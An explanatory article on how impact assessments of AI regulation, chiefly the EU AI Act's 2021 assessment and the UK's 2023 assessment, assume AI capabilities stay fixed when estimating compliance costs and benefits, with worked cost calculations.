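# Fixed-capability assumptions in cost-benefit analyses of AI regulation

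## What does it mean for a cost-benefit analysis to hold AI capabilities fixed?

Before a government regulates artificial intelligence, it usually estimates the rule's costs and benefits over several years, often ten. To do this, an analyst has to assume something about what AI systems will be able to do in each of those years. The analyst holds capabilities fixed by assuming, whether or not anyone writes it down, that AI systems in every later year will be able to do only what the systems on sale at the start can do. "Fixed-capability assumption" is a descriptive label for this, not an established term in economics or law. "Capability" means what the systems can do, not how many people use them or how much buyers spend on them.

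### How an impact assessment works

An impact assessment is an official document that estimates the effects of a proposed rule and its alternatives. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) and the UK government's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), two of the manuals that officials follow, describe much the same procedure. For example, suppose a rule would require every company selling AI software for screening job applicants to test it for bias and file a report twice a year.

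The analyst starts with the baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. It covers how many companies would sell such software, how many applicants they would screen, and how many people would miss out on a job because of a biased score. The UK government calls the baseline "business as usual" and warns that this does not mean doing nothing, because firms and public bodies go on pursuing their aims without any new law. The analyst then sets out the options. British officials normally analyse about five in detail, including business as usual, a version that only just meets the objective, and more and less ambitious variants of the preferred option.

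Then the analyst picks a horizon, the number of years over which to count costs and benefits. British guidance sets it at the starting year plus ten more for regulations, and at sixty years for roads and railways. The Commission bases it on how long the measure is likely to last and how long its effects take to appear.

Money in later years counts for less, since people generally prefer to have benefits sooner and pay costs later. Analysts express this preference through a discount rate. The Commission recommends 3% a year after inflation. The Green Book rate is 3.5% for the first thirty years, with a lower rate for effects on life and health, and it came under review later in 2026 in HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026). At 3.5%, a benefit of £1,000 in year five has a present value of £842. Adding up the discounted differences between benefits and costs gives the net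 present value:

NPV = Σ (Bᵢ − Cᵢ) / (1 + r)ⁱ

Here Bᵢ and Cᵢ are the benefits and costs in year i, r is the discount rate, and the sum covers every year of the analysis. A positive result means the rule does more good than harm, to the extent that the analyst could express both in money.

The choice of discount rate can change how the options rank. In a European Commission example of three projects with the same initial cost, the one whose returns arrive latest ranks first at a rate of 1% and last at 10%. Over ten years, discounting does little to reduce the error from holding AI capabilities fixed, even though it gives the least weight to the years when today's picture of AI is most out of date. At 3%, a euro in year ten still counts for 74 cents, and years six to ten carry 46% of the total weight of a constant yearly sum.

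Some effects are left out of the net present value because analysts can't put a monetary value on them. The UK government calls these effects "unmonetisable" and gives national security as an example. Analysts describe them in words or non-monetary numbers alongside the net present value. They can also calculate a switching value, which is how much the unmonetised benefit would have to be worth for the rule to break even, and then judge whether that figure is believable.

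### The Standard Cost Model

Compliance cost is what regulated parties spend to meet a rule, including paperwork and changes to products. For the paperwork, the European Commission has its officials use the Standard Cost Model, which multiplies a price by a quantity. The price is the time an action takes multiplied by an hourly tariff. The quantity is the number of businesses multiplied by how often each must act. For the invented rule, with hourly pay of €40 plus the Commission's default 25% for overheads, the sum takes three lines:

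- Price: 40 hours × €50 an hour = €2,000 per report
- Quantity: 1,000 companies × 2 reports a year = 2,000 reports
- Cost: €2,000 × 2,000 = €4 million a year

Officials subtract the cost of any obligation that the new rule removes. They also subtract the cost of work that companies would have done anyway, which the Commission calls the business-as-usual factor. The model covers only administrative work. If a company has to retrain its software because it fails the bias test, that spending is an adjustment cost, which officials estimate separately by adding up tasks and hours in a similar way.

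The figure of 40 hours comes from interviews, surveys or comparison with similar tasks. It stands for the time a "normally efficient" business needs with the tools businesses have when the figure is collected. At a 3% discount rate, €4 million a year for ten years comes to about €34 million. If AI systems take over part of the drafting and the hours fall by a fifth each year after the first, the total drops to €16 million. If the screening software grows more complicated and each report takes 10% longer than the year before, the total rises to €53 million. Both rates of change are invented, and the calculation is not evidence for either, but it shows that the total depends heavily on one number, which an official may have collected in a single round of interviews.

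This way of counting has also been used for AI law. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) based its compliance-cost estimates for the EU's proposed AI law on the time each required activity would take.

### Where capability enters the sum

AI capability can affect a rule's net benefit in four places, and one line holds them all:

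Net benefit in a year = (harm without the rule × share of harm averted) − compliance cost − forgone benefit

Forgone benefit is the value lost because a rule delays, limits or prevents a use of AI. Suppose biased software does €20 million of harm a year and the screening rule averts 40% of it, or €8 million. Compliance costs €4 million a year, and employers lose €1 million a year in forgone benefit because good products reach them late. The rule's net benefit is then €3 million a year, or about €26 million in present value over ten years.

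Now suppose the software improves. In year one it ranks CVs and a manager reads the top twenty. By year six it interviews the candidates and rejects most of them before any manager sees their applications.

Harm without the rule could rise or fall. The later software might judge people more fairly than the CV ranker did, or it might do more damage because nobody checks its decisions. The share of harm that the rule averts also changes. A bias test written for ranked lists may miss problems in a spoken interview, while better testing tools may catch more. Compliance cost changes with the hours, as described above, and a six-month delay forgoes more benefit when the product is better.

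With the other figures unchanged, the rule breaks even when it averts 25% of the harm. If the test becomes less effective and catches only 20%, the rule loses €1 million a year, and an analyst who fixed the share at 40% in year one will have no way of noticing. Whether such errors tend to make regulation look better or worse than it is depends on which of the four terms changes most.

### Three things that look like the same assumption

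Critics of an impact assessment sometimes say that it "ignores AI progress" when they mean something else.

Fixed adoption is the assumption that the same share of people or firms will keep using AI. An analyst can drop this assumption and still hold capability fixed, for example by projecting that the share of employers using screening software will rise from a tenth to half in ten years, but that the software will still only rank CVs. An analyst can also hold adoption fixed and project that the software will become much better.

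An analysis can project that the market will be worth six times as much and still assume the same kind of product, so a forecast of market growth is no evidence that the analyst has considered changes in capability. If six times as many copies of the year-one software are in use, and each term grows in proportion, then harm, compliance cost and forgone benefit all multiply by six, the share of harm averted stays at 40%, and the yearly gain rises from €3 million to €18 million. Proportional growth makes the net gain or loss larger but can't change its sign. A change in capability alters the terms relative to one another, so it can turn a net gain into a net loss, or the reverse.

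When spending rises, sales figures also don't show whether more customers are buying or the same customers are paying more for a better product. The UK government illustrates the general problem with mobile phones, whose prices have risen because the phones do more, and says that price indices do not account for such changes in quality. It allows, but does not require, officials to reflect quality in their real prices.

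Leaving an effect unquantified is also different from holding capability fixed. An official might describe, without figures, the harm that far more capable systems could do in year eight. That description does not hold capability fixed. Another official might estimate the harm from biased screening to the nearest thousand euros, based on last year's products, and apply the figure to the whole decade. This estimate looks more rigorous, but it assumes that capability stays the same. Putting a price on more effects does not remove that assumption if every price is based on the software of year one.

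### What official manuals ask about technological change

In its guidance, the European Commission already tells officials to include important technological developments, such as emerging technologies, in the baseline if they are relevant to the policy field and to the expected effects of the rule. It says analysts should ideally compare a policy's effect in a later year with the baseline for that year, not with the situation at the start. It also asks them to be aware of plausible surprises and breaks in trend, which are hard to quantify because past data do not contain them.

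The Commission illustrates the point with a rule that makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient. If total mileage stays constant, emissions fall by about 10%. If mileage grows by 20%, emissions end up about 8% higher than at the start, and the rule misses its target. The example shows why baselines matter, but it assumes that without the rule only mileage would change and the cars would stay the same. An official who applied the same approach to AI would project more users and more queries but assume that the system's capabilities stay the same.

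The Commission's guidance on costs is uneven. For adjustment costs, officials should assess whether technological innovation, learning by doing, or firms entering and leaving the market will change the cost over the life of the law, and test the result against other assumptions if possible. A shorter checklist elsewhere in the Toolbox reduces this to "correct for digitalisation". Under the step-by-step guide to the Standard Cost Model, officials should clearly explain their assumptions about the number of businesses, especially over long horizons, so that number may change over time. But the guide includes no instruction to project the hours spent on compliance, which AI capabilities could affect most in an AI rule made up largely of documentation.

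The Toolbox defines baseline assumptions as all those underlying the baseline, including implicit ones, and requires officials to document every assumption in an annex to the assessment. An official who holds AI capability constant should therefore say so there. But the Commission also accepts that effort should be proportionate to the stakes, that many baselines will be qualitative, and that "emerging technologies" need to be included only where officials consider them relevant. An official short of time could use any of these provisions to justify leaving the matter out. The wording may change, as the Commission announced revisions to its Better Regulation rulebook in a Communication on 28 April 2026. The environmental law organisation ClientEarth criticised the Communication in *EU’s Better Regulation update fails to put science and people back* (2026).

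In its manual on assessing proposals, the UK government suggests that officials consider six kinds of outside influence, including technology. It asks them to separate a measure's effects from market trends that would have happened anyway, and to stress-test assumptions that are uncertain or likely to change. It also notes that computers have become cheaper relative to other goods, and asks officials to include such price changes when they significantly affect the result. This guidance would let an official include capability growth in an assessment, but it is looser than the manual's rules on climate change. A proposal whose horizon ends before 2040 must use a scenario of 2°C of warming, and one that runs to 2040 or later must consider at least two scenarios, of 2°C and 4°C. An official who would prefer to assume an unchanged climate therefore has to depart from the guidance openly.

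American federal agencies analyse their large rules under Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The original Circular dates from 2003. In April 2023, OMB proposed a revision to reflect newer economic and scientific understanding (Hay and Xie 2023, *Circular A-4*), and it issued the final version that November. The revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 Circular. (*Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) also dates the rescission to February, but Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, dates it to January.) An agency that writes a rule for AI under the reinstated Circular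 is using general guidance more than twenty years old.

### Frozen efficiency, an older relative

Energy analysts have long made a similar assumption on purpose. In a "frozen efficiency" baseline, population and output grow as expected, but every boiler, lorry and steelworks keeps using as much energy per unit of output as it did in the starting year. If steel production doubles, so does the energy used to make it. Analysts use this baseline for comparison, not as a forecast. The gap between it and a realistic projection shows how much technical improvement is built into the projection.

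In "Dangerous Assumptions", a 2008 commentary in *Nature*, Roger Pielke, Tom Wigley and Christopher Green compared the reference scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change with a baseline in which technology did not improve. They found that the scenarios already assumed most of the improvement in energy efficiency and clean supply needed to stabilise the climate would happen without climate policy. In their view, this made the remaining task look much smaller than it was.

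They complained that analysts had assumed too much technical progress, whereas a fixed-capability analysis of AI assumes none. In both cases, the baseline assumes a path for technology that most readers of the final number never see. Energy analysts at least label their frozen line as frozen, and anyone can redraw it with a different rate of improvement. An AI assessment that multiplies this year's hours and harms by ten also assumes frozen technology, usually without labeling the assumption.

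## What did the EU AI Act's impact assessment hold fixed?

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that grades students or decides who gets into a school. The official estimates of what those duties would cost come from two documents from April 2021. One is a study by Renda and colleagues, a team from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. The other is the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which used the study's unit costs but arrived at a much smaller total. In both, spending on AI rises steeply up to 2025 and companies get used to the rules, but the AI systems and the work of making them comply stay as they were in 2020.

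### The cost of one "AI unit"

Custom AI systems cost from about €5,000 to €250,000 at the time, so Renda and colleagues had no typical system to base their cost estimates on. They used an artificial unit of €170,000 worth of AI instead. A system that cost €340,000 to develop counts as two units.

They then listed what an average firm would have to do for one unit under each of five requirements. Showing that a system is accurate, for instance, means calculating an accuracy metric and writing an explanation of it for laypeople. Showing that it is robust means testing it against inputs designed to fool it. They took the minutes for each task from standard tables that the German government uses to estimate the cost of regulation of all kinds. The tasks added up to 343 hours a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour, the average for the information and communication sector. Purchases and extra staff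 added €18,300: €500 for data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for a fifth of a full-time employee. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17.22% of the unit's value.

| Requirement | Hours of listed tasks | Total cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86.3 | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37.2 | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | 113.3 | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27.0 | €7,764 |
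| Robustness and accuracy | 79.2 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343.0 | €29,277 |

Most of the experts at one workshop told the team that €32 an hour was too low for people who work on AI. The hourly rate is easy to correct, but the number of hours is harder because it depends on what the system does. The oversight cost estimate includes roughly a tenth of a full-time employee. That may be plenty if a person approves suggestions one at a time, but far too little if the system takes hundreds of steps before anyone checks.

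### From one unit to the whole market

To get from one unit to the EU economy, Renda and colleagues used a single formula:

Cost in a year = (EU spending on AI that year ÷ €170,000) × €29,277

The €170,000 reference value cancels out of the total because the €29,277 cost estimate was made relative to it. The analysts said that another reference value would have given the same total, provided the experts judged the costs against it. The formula reduces to 17.22% of whatever Europeans spend on AI.

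The spending estimates are based on figures from two market research firms and the assumption that the EU accounts for 22% of the world total every year. In the high case, EU spending grows from €10.7 billion in 2020 to €66.3 billion in 2025, or from about 63,000 units to 390,000. Compliance costs grow by the same factor, from €1.8 billion to €11.4 billion. In the low case, spending reaches €31.7 billion and compliance costs reach €5.5 billion.

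The range of "€5.5 billion to €11.4 billion" reflects only the difference between two sales forecasts, though readers will probably take it as the range of what compliance might cost. The team put no range on the hours or the unit cost, because doing so for every assumption "would push the uncertainty to a very high level". That is a fair description of the uncertainty, but it seems an odd reason to omit it.

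The team expected the unit to account for complexity, since a more advanced system costs more and so counts as more units. This works reasonably well for two systems on sale in the same year. It works badly over time, because the price of a given AI capability changes and the formula doesn't measure what a system can do. Suppose a customer-service system that cost €170,000 in 2020 costs €17,000 in 2025. The formula cuts its estimated compliance cost from €29,277 to €2,928, although the tests and paperwork may take just as long as before. If the company instead keeps spending €170,000 and gets a system that does ten times as much, the estimate stays at €29,277.

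A smaller problem is that the estimate omits older systems still in use. The €29,277 is an annual cost, but the team multiplied it only by the number of units developed in the year in question. A system that a company bought in 2021 and still runs in 2025 adds nothing to the 2025 figure.

### The deduction for existing practice

Companies would do some of this work without any law. To estimate how much, Renda and colleagues ranked 17 sectors by how heavily they use data, assuming that data-heavy sectors already keep good records. They assumed that IT, the top sector, would avoid 50% of the cost and that the others would avoid proportionally less; transport avoided only 5.6% in 2020. They also assumed that the other sectors would catch up as companies learned the rules, with the largest increases from 2023 on, because they expected the law to pass in 2022. The average deduction grows from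 9% to 36% over the period, and the cost of a unit falls to €18,629.

Compliance costs do change in this study, but the change comes from firms learning to use a fixed set of tools. The IT sector's deduction is 50% in both 2020 and 2025, although its firms know the most about AI and would presumably be the first to get better tools for testing and documentation. The other sectors move toward the best practice of 2020, and two of them, finance and technical services, reach it in 2025.

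With the deduction, regulating every AI system would cost between €3.5 billion and €7.3 billion in 2025. A law that covers only high-risk systems, which the team put at 10% of the market, would cost €347 million to €726 million. The team acknowledged that nobody knew the true share and that companies might change what they build in response to the law.

| Input, high case | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
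| EU spending on AI | €10.7 billion | €66.3 billion |
| EU share of world spending | 22% | 22% |
| Hourly labour cost | €32 | €32 |
| Cost per unit before deduction | €29,277 | €29,277 |
| Average deduction | 9% | 36% |
| Deduction for the IT sector | 50% | 50% |
| High-risk share of AI | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of a high-risk-only law | €167 million | €726 million |

### Step 9 and the linear projection

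Renda and colleagues followed a ten-step method whose ninth step addresses this problem. In that step, the analyst should assess whether compliance costs will change over the life of the law, because of technological innovation or other factors, and test the assumptions about that change if possible.

The team used "the linear projection of cost estimates to the future", which means that, before the deduction is applied, the unit cost stays constant and the total rises in line with the market. The team reasoned that costs would be high when the law was new and then fall gradually to an equilibrium, and that its estimates were already close to that long-run level because they came from benchmarks in existing markets.

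This is a good answer to the worry that first-year costs will be projected forever. It also suits some of the products the team used as benchmarks for certification, such as laptops, lifts and air conditioners, because engineers learn the rules and next year's lift needs about the same tests as this year's. For AI, the argument assumes that a long-run cost level exists. The 2020 figures could be very close to the long-run cost of compliance for the kind of system built in 2020 and still be far too high or too low for the systems of 2025. The team gave no alternative path for the unit cost, so readers can't tell from the study how much its results depend on this assumption.

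A separate cost estimate covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it develops its products. It assumes that companies will have to keep updating these procedures because AI "is changing substantially and rapidly." The estimate includes one full-time employee for this work at €62,400 a year, which treats the speed of change as constant.

The team also estimated costs for 2020 to 2025 and assumed that the law would take effect in 2022. Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, and an amendment has since moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The projection therefore ends before any company has to comply with those rules. Anyone who uses the unit cost today is applying estimates of hours from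 2020 to AI systems that may be in use in 2028.

### How the Commission got to a smaller number

The European Commission used about €10,000 a unit instead of the €29,277, because it kept only three of the five requirements (data, documentation and information for users). It treated robustness and accuracy as costing nothing extra for a well-run company, which has to make sure its product works anyway. It assigned human oversight to the companies that use AI, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year, and left that cost out of its overview of total costs.

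After allowing for existing practice and what it called a steep learning curve, the Commission estimated compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 per system by 2025. It described this as roughly 4% to 5% of €170,000, though the correct range is 3.5% to 4.1%. If the law covered all AI, 4% to 5% of the €65 billion in spending would be about €3 billion. The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, which reduced the total to between €100 million and €500 million, plus around €100 million for outside verification.

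These choices were defensible in 2021, but the two requirements that the Commission excluded from the developer's costs make up 63% of the study's unit cost and are the most sensitive to changes in capability. A buyer notices quickly if a simple classifier doesn't work, so market pressure leads developers to do much of the testing anyway. It is less obvious that a buyer would notice rare failures in a system that does many different things, or failures that hurt someone else. The oversight cost also depends on how much the system does between human checks.

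When the Commission ranked its options, it rated them on a scale from "0" to "+++" and did not weigh these costs against a euro value for the harm avoided.

### "How will the problem evolve?"

A forecast of AI capability would naturally belong in section 2.3 of the assessment, which is about half a page long and mostly concerns trust. The European Commission expected that companies would adopt a growing number of unenforceable ethical principles, that untrustworthy products would provoke a backlash, and that customers would eventually favour big brands with a good record.

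The impact assessment contains two predictions about the technology itself. The first is that better methods for making algorithms transparent and fair might improve the situation, though unevenly across Europe. This is a brief forecast of capability, and it points toward less harm. The second, a forecast of adoption, is that as AI develops, people will use it in more situations and sectors, so the problems already described will affect an "ever-growing share of citizens' life". Neither prediction covers systems that might cause new kinds of problems because they can do new things.

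In the impact assessment's introduction, officials acknowledged that AI, combined with robotics and connected devices, was gaining the potential to do complex tasks "far beyond human capacity". They also warned that some systems keep learning after they go on sale and may behave in unforeseen ways. But a footnote gives a better idea of the products they were considering. In it, they noted that most AI systems at the time were still rule-based, meaning that programmers had written out the steps by hand.

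The baseline even includes a break in trend, which analysts should consider under the Commission's manual. In March 2020 a market research firm predicted that sales of facial recognition would grow by 14.5% a year. Three months later, after claims that the technology was discriminatory, IBM stopped selling it and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The Commission concluded that, without regulation, forecasts of the AI market might be too optimistic. This was sensible, but it concerned only a change in demand. The assessment does not include a similar scenario in which AI capabilities suddenly improve.

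The Commission tried to handle change through the design of the law. It chose a broad definition of AI because a narrower, technology-specific one could quickly go out of date. It also wanted a list of high-risk uses that legislators could extend, an expert group to watch technological developments, and a review five years after the rules began to apply. This is a reasonable way to write a law about a technology that nobody can forecast well. But it does little to improve the cost estimate, because each new entry on the list raises the share of systems that the law covers, and the estimated share of 5% to 15% reflects the uses that officials had in mind in 2021.

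### General-purpose models

Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would apply only to products sold to end users, and that any development further up the supply chain would come under regulation when it reached the market inside a finished product. This assumption leaves out general-purpose models, which developers train for many possible tasks and which other companies then build into their own products.

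Suppose a company spends €1 billion developing such a model, and one applies the formula to it anyway. Dividing by €170,000 gives about 5,882 units, and at €29,277 each the company would owe about €172 million a year. That total includes some two million hours of staff tasks. Part of this is time for getting to know the rules, which the formula appears to count 5,882 times. With the IT sector's 50% deduction, the figure is €86 million.

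Neither number is a forecast, because the most advanced system in the team's illustration cost €340,000 and the experts who checked the 17.22% had a €170,000 product in mind. Some of the work, such as explaining an accuracy metric to laypeople, hardly grows with the size of the model. Other work could be much larger or of a different kind. For example, the team's list of robustness tasks doesn't include searching for dangerous abilities that nobody designed into the model. The unit cost is the wrong tool for a product like this, and such products now underlie much of the AI that people use.

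The Act was updated to address general-purpose models before the impact assessment's estimates were. None of the options that the European Commission compared in 2021 put separate duties on these models. National governments added a first version of such duties to their negotiating position in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the European Parliament proposed duties for what it called foundation models in June 2023. The final Act has rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". These rules were among the first parts of the Act to apply.

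The 2021 estimates therefore do not cover these duties, which are the part of the Act that deals most directly with the most capable systems. The Commission could have assessed them when it proposed amending the Act in November 2025, but it carried out no impact assessment for the changes (European Commission, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025).

### The €30 billion dispute

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published a paper saying that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. News outlets reported this in headlines about a $36 billion law. CEPS, the think tank behind the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the figure misused its work.

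CEPS suspected that the Center had multiplied 17% by the high forecast for all AI spending from 2021 to 2025. The study's high-case costs for those five years, before any deduction, add up to €31.3 billion, which supports this. CEPS objected that most of the costs fall only on high-risk systems, which the study put at 10% of the market, and that the full 17% applies only to a company that meets none of the requirements already. With both corrections, the five-year cost is about €2.4 billion in the high case and €1.0 billion in the low one, so the Center's number was too high by a factor of at least twelve on the study's own assumptions.

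CEPS was also right that the Act does not treat whole sectors as high-risk. The Center had counted 35% of the economy by value, including all of education and health. CEPS's third complaint is weaker. It disputed the Center's claim that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that requires a quality management system. CEPS answered that the study had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set the system up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. But Renda and colleagues had added these together and given a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no such system in place. The Center's figure is about the top of that range, and is a fair reading of the study if presented as a worst case for the first year.

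CEPS accepted that the true costs could be higher or lower, but its corrections all concern how many systems the 17% applies to and how much of the work is new to the companies. In its reply, CEPS did not discuss whether 17% would still be the right starting point after five more years of AI development. British officials later reused the unit cost in their own assessment.

### The savings estimates of 2025

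By 2025 the European Commission's priority was to cut the burden of its digital laws. *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (European Commission, 2025) announced a package of changes that could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Most of that is unrelated to AI. The Commission projected that the amendments to the AI Act would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The largest identifiable part comes from extending lighter rules, including simpler technical documentation, from small and medium-sized companies to those one size up. Eunews (2025) reported that this extension was expected to save at least €225 million a year.

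The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were technical and there were no policy options to compare. It set out this reasoning and the estimated savings in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which used existing data and consultations with companies and in many cases built on the 2021 assessment. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, published by the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the savings estimates for the wider package "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warned that other, negative effects could outweigh the savings.

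The expected savings are hard to reconcile with the earlier cost estimate. In 2021 the Commission estimated that complying with the high-risk rules would cost a total of €100 million to €500 million in 2025. Four years later it expected to save an amount in the same range by trimming those rules. This may be partly because the amendments also cover duties that the earlier estimate left out, such as a general obligation on companies to make sure their staff understand AI.

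The €225 million that the Commission hoped to save for one size of company is more than the 2021 study's high estimate for documents and record-keeping across every high-risk unit in the EU, which was about €171 million in 2025. But the lighter rules also apply to quality management, which the study had assumed would cost €71,400 a year per company. If about 3,150 companies saved that entire sum, the total would reach €225 million. The result depends on how many companies of this size will sell high-risk AI and how much of the work they can drop.

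A savings estimate based on the old unit costs also assumes fixed AI capabilities, but counts the old costs as savings. If AI systems draft most of the documentation by 2028, abolishing a form will save less than officials thought. If more capable systems need longer documentation, abolishing the form will save more, but regulators will also lose more information. The European Commission did not expect the amendments to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they leave the range of regulated systems and the substantive requirements unchanged. This reasoning considers only the text of the law, and the systems it regulates will differ from those that officials assessed in 2021.

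## What did British and American assessments hold fixed?

In March 2023 the British government published a plan for regulating AI and estimated its cost in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023). The assessment compared three policies with leaving the law as it was. Under the mildest, existing regulators could choose whether to follow a set of AI principles. Under the government's preferred policy, a law would require those regulators to take the principles into account, and a central team of about 50 people would help them. The strictest policy would create a new AI regulator to enforce rules copied from the EU's draft AI Act. For the largest item, the cost of making an AI system comply, officials used figures that Renda and colleagues had prepared for the EU.

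Officials counted costs and benefits over ten years from 2023 and discounted them at 3.5% a year.

| Present value over ten years | Voluntary principles | Duty on existing regulators (preferred) | New central regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs | £107.4m | £201.9m | £6,664.0m |
| All costs | £203.4m | £387.0m | £7,566.7m |
| Benefits with a money value | £35.9m | £35.9m | £56.7m |
| Net present value | −£167.6m | −£351.1m | −£7,510.1m |
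| Reduction in harm | "Low" | "Medium" | "High" |

By this calculation, every policy has a net cost, and the one that officials expected to reduce harm the most has by far the largest. They still recommended the duty on existing regulators because they thought it best balanced addressing risks against limiting the burden on business.

### Where the £37,000 comes from

Officials assumed that complying with the central regulator's rules would cost £36,981 a year for each high-risk system. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that built the government's model, describes the method behind this figure in a set of annexes, *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023).

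Frontier Economics started with the EU study's 343 hours of tasks, its extra staff and its purchases, but used a British wage of £30.35 an hour. That came to £26,345. Frontier halved this, as the EU study had done for IT companies, then added £20,734 for getting the system certified. The total was £33,906 for a small or medium-sized company.

The government's estimate of £36,981 differs from the consultants' estimate for a smaller company only in the wage. Officials valued an hour of work at £36.45, including overheads, and at that rate the consultants' calculation gives £36,981, to within a pound. British officials therefore used the EU study's hours for a 2020 AI system to estimate the cost of documenting and testing one in 2032.

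Officials rated their confidence in each assumption as green, amber or red. They gave the £37,000 a green, which is fair if the question is whether the number has a published source. They gave a red to three assumptions of their own about the preferred policy: that companies would spend 10% of the EU amount per system, that 80% of AI companies would take some action, and that 10% of other companies using AI would. The comment on each was "No evidence to support this estimate". None of the ratings covers how long an assumption will stay true.

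### More systems of the same kind

In the British model, the revenue of UK companies that sell AI grows from £11.4 billion in 2023 to £24.4 billion in 2032. Frontier Economics attributed 28% of each year's growth to new companies and 72% to companies offering more products. It based this split on a comparison of growth in the number of AI companies (9.4% a year) with growth in their revenue (24%), and assumed that revenue grows because companies add products.

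The model treats every improvement in quality as an increase in quantity. Suppose a company sells one product, a program that sorts customer emails, and its revenue doubles because the program can now answer them too. In the model, the company now has more products, each needing the same paperwork as the original, so the cost estimate rises even though the company still sells only one.

Regulators' costs grow too. Officials expected more AI systems to mean more risk, and therefore more staff, so they assumed the number of additional staff would grow half as fast as the industry's revenue, whereas the consultants had used the full rate. In this calculation, risk depends on the number of systems and not on what each can do.

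Several other inputs stay the same for ten years:

- the £36,981 per high-risk system, and £3,305 for other systems that deal with people
- the share of businesses with high-risk systems, at 8.1%
- the share of AI companies whose products the central regulator would ban, at 3.25%
- the cost of employing one regulator, at about £106,000 a year

Officials estimated how many companies build AI for their own use from research on 2020, when about 40% of businesses that had adopted AI developed it in-house. This fixed input matters more than it seems to, because these companies, which are outside the AI industry, would pay most of the cost of complying with the central regulator. In 2023, they would pay £512.8 million, while companies that sell AI would pay £48.8 million.

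AI progress could raise or lower this share substantially. A retailer that built its own sales forecaster in 2020 might subscribe to a general-purpose model in 2028 and have little left to document. Or AI might make programming so easy that far more retailers build their own tools. Officials tested shares of 20% and 60%, along with a lower share of AI companies at the bottom end, because they weren't sure how many businesses the rules would affect. In these tests, the central regulator's net loss ranged from £4.4 billion to £10.5 billion.

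### The benefits side

The only benefit with a money value comes from trust. If regulation makes people trust AI more, they should buy more of it, and AI companies should make more profit. For the preferred policy in 2023, the main calculation is:

0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million

Experts guessed that the policy would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Officials counted only 40% of that increase, because two of the five kinds of risk that worry shoppers seemed relevant to AI regulation. They then assumed that each one-point increase in trust raises purchases by 12%, and multiplied the result by the industry's revenue and profit margin. The 12% comes from a survey of online shoppers in Pakistan, as Frontier Economics acknowledged. Only revenue changes over the decade, so the calculation assumes that people will respond to regulation the same way after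 nine years of increasingly capable AI as they did at the start.

Officials put a money value on forgone benefits only where the regulator would ban a product, and even then they counted only the seller's lost profit. They described customers' losses only in words. They also gave no total for the harm that regulation would prevent, although preventing that harm is the main reason to regulate.

Officials did work through one example, using a 2018 study that estimated workplace discrimination cost Britain £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that cost and regulation cut AI's share by 10%, the benefit would be "roughly £100m" (£127 million before rounding). Officials couldn't tell what period the study's estimate covered because the study was no longer online, and they left the benefit out of the totals.

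The £127 million comes from an example that officials put in a box. If it is a yearly figure, it is worth about £1 billion over the decade, and including it would change the headline result for the preferred policy from a loss of £351 million to a gain of more than £600 million. The 1% would presumably rise if AI took over more hiring decisions, or fall if AI became fairer than the managers it replaced.

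Lower compliance costs, by contrast, can't turn the loss into a gain, because even if compliance were free, the preferred policy would show a loss of £149 million and the central regulator a loss of £846 million. With the government's cost estimates, the preferred policy would need to prevent a little over £40 million of additional harm a year to break even, and the central regulator roughly £900 million. Whether AI will do that much preventable harm in Britain by 2032 depends heavily on what it can do by then.

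### The officials' own warning

In a table of risks to the analysis, the officials listed new dangers from technological developments and warned that "The analysis undertaken could be outdated." They answered that the preferred policy would develop over time, with close monitoring. They also argued that rigid laws could quickly go out of date, and pointed out that the Commission proposed the EU AI Act before ChatGPT existed, so the Act was not set up to deal with it.

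This is a good argument for a flexible policy, but it applies equally to the estimate. The EU unit cost dates from the EU proposal, and the consultants finished their main report in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The net present value also leaves out any benefit from the preferred policy being easy to change.

Officials tested four assumptions: how many businesses the rules would affect, how many systems each business has, what share of systems is high-risk, and how much trust affects demand. Raising the high-risk share from 8% to 33% increased the central regulator's loss to £21.9 billion. The 33% came from a survey in which that share of companies thought the EU's definitions might cover them, not from an expectation that AI would take on riskier work. None of the tests changed the hours per system or the systems' capabilities.

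### Declining to give a number

Three years later, officials faced the same problem in the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers four options for the law on training AI with copyright works. The options range from requiring a licence in every case to letting developers use any work they can lawfully access. Officials gave no monetary costs or benefits for any of them, and no longer named a preferred one, because the evidence and the international situation were "evolving rapidly".

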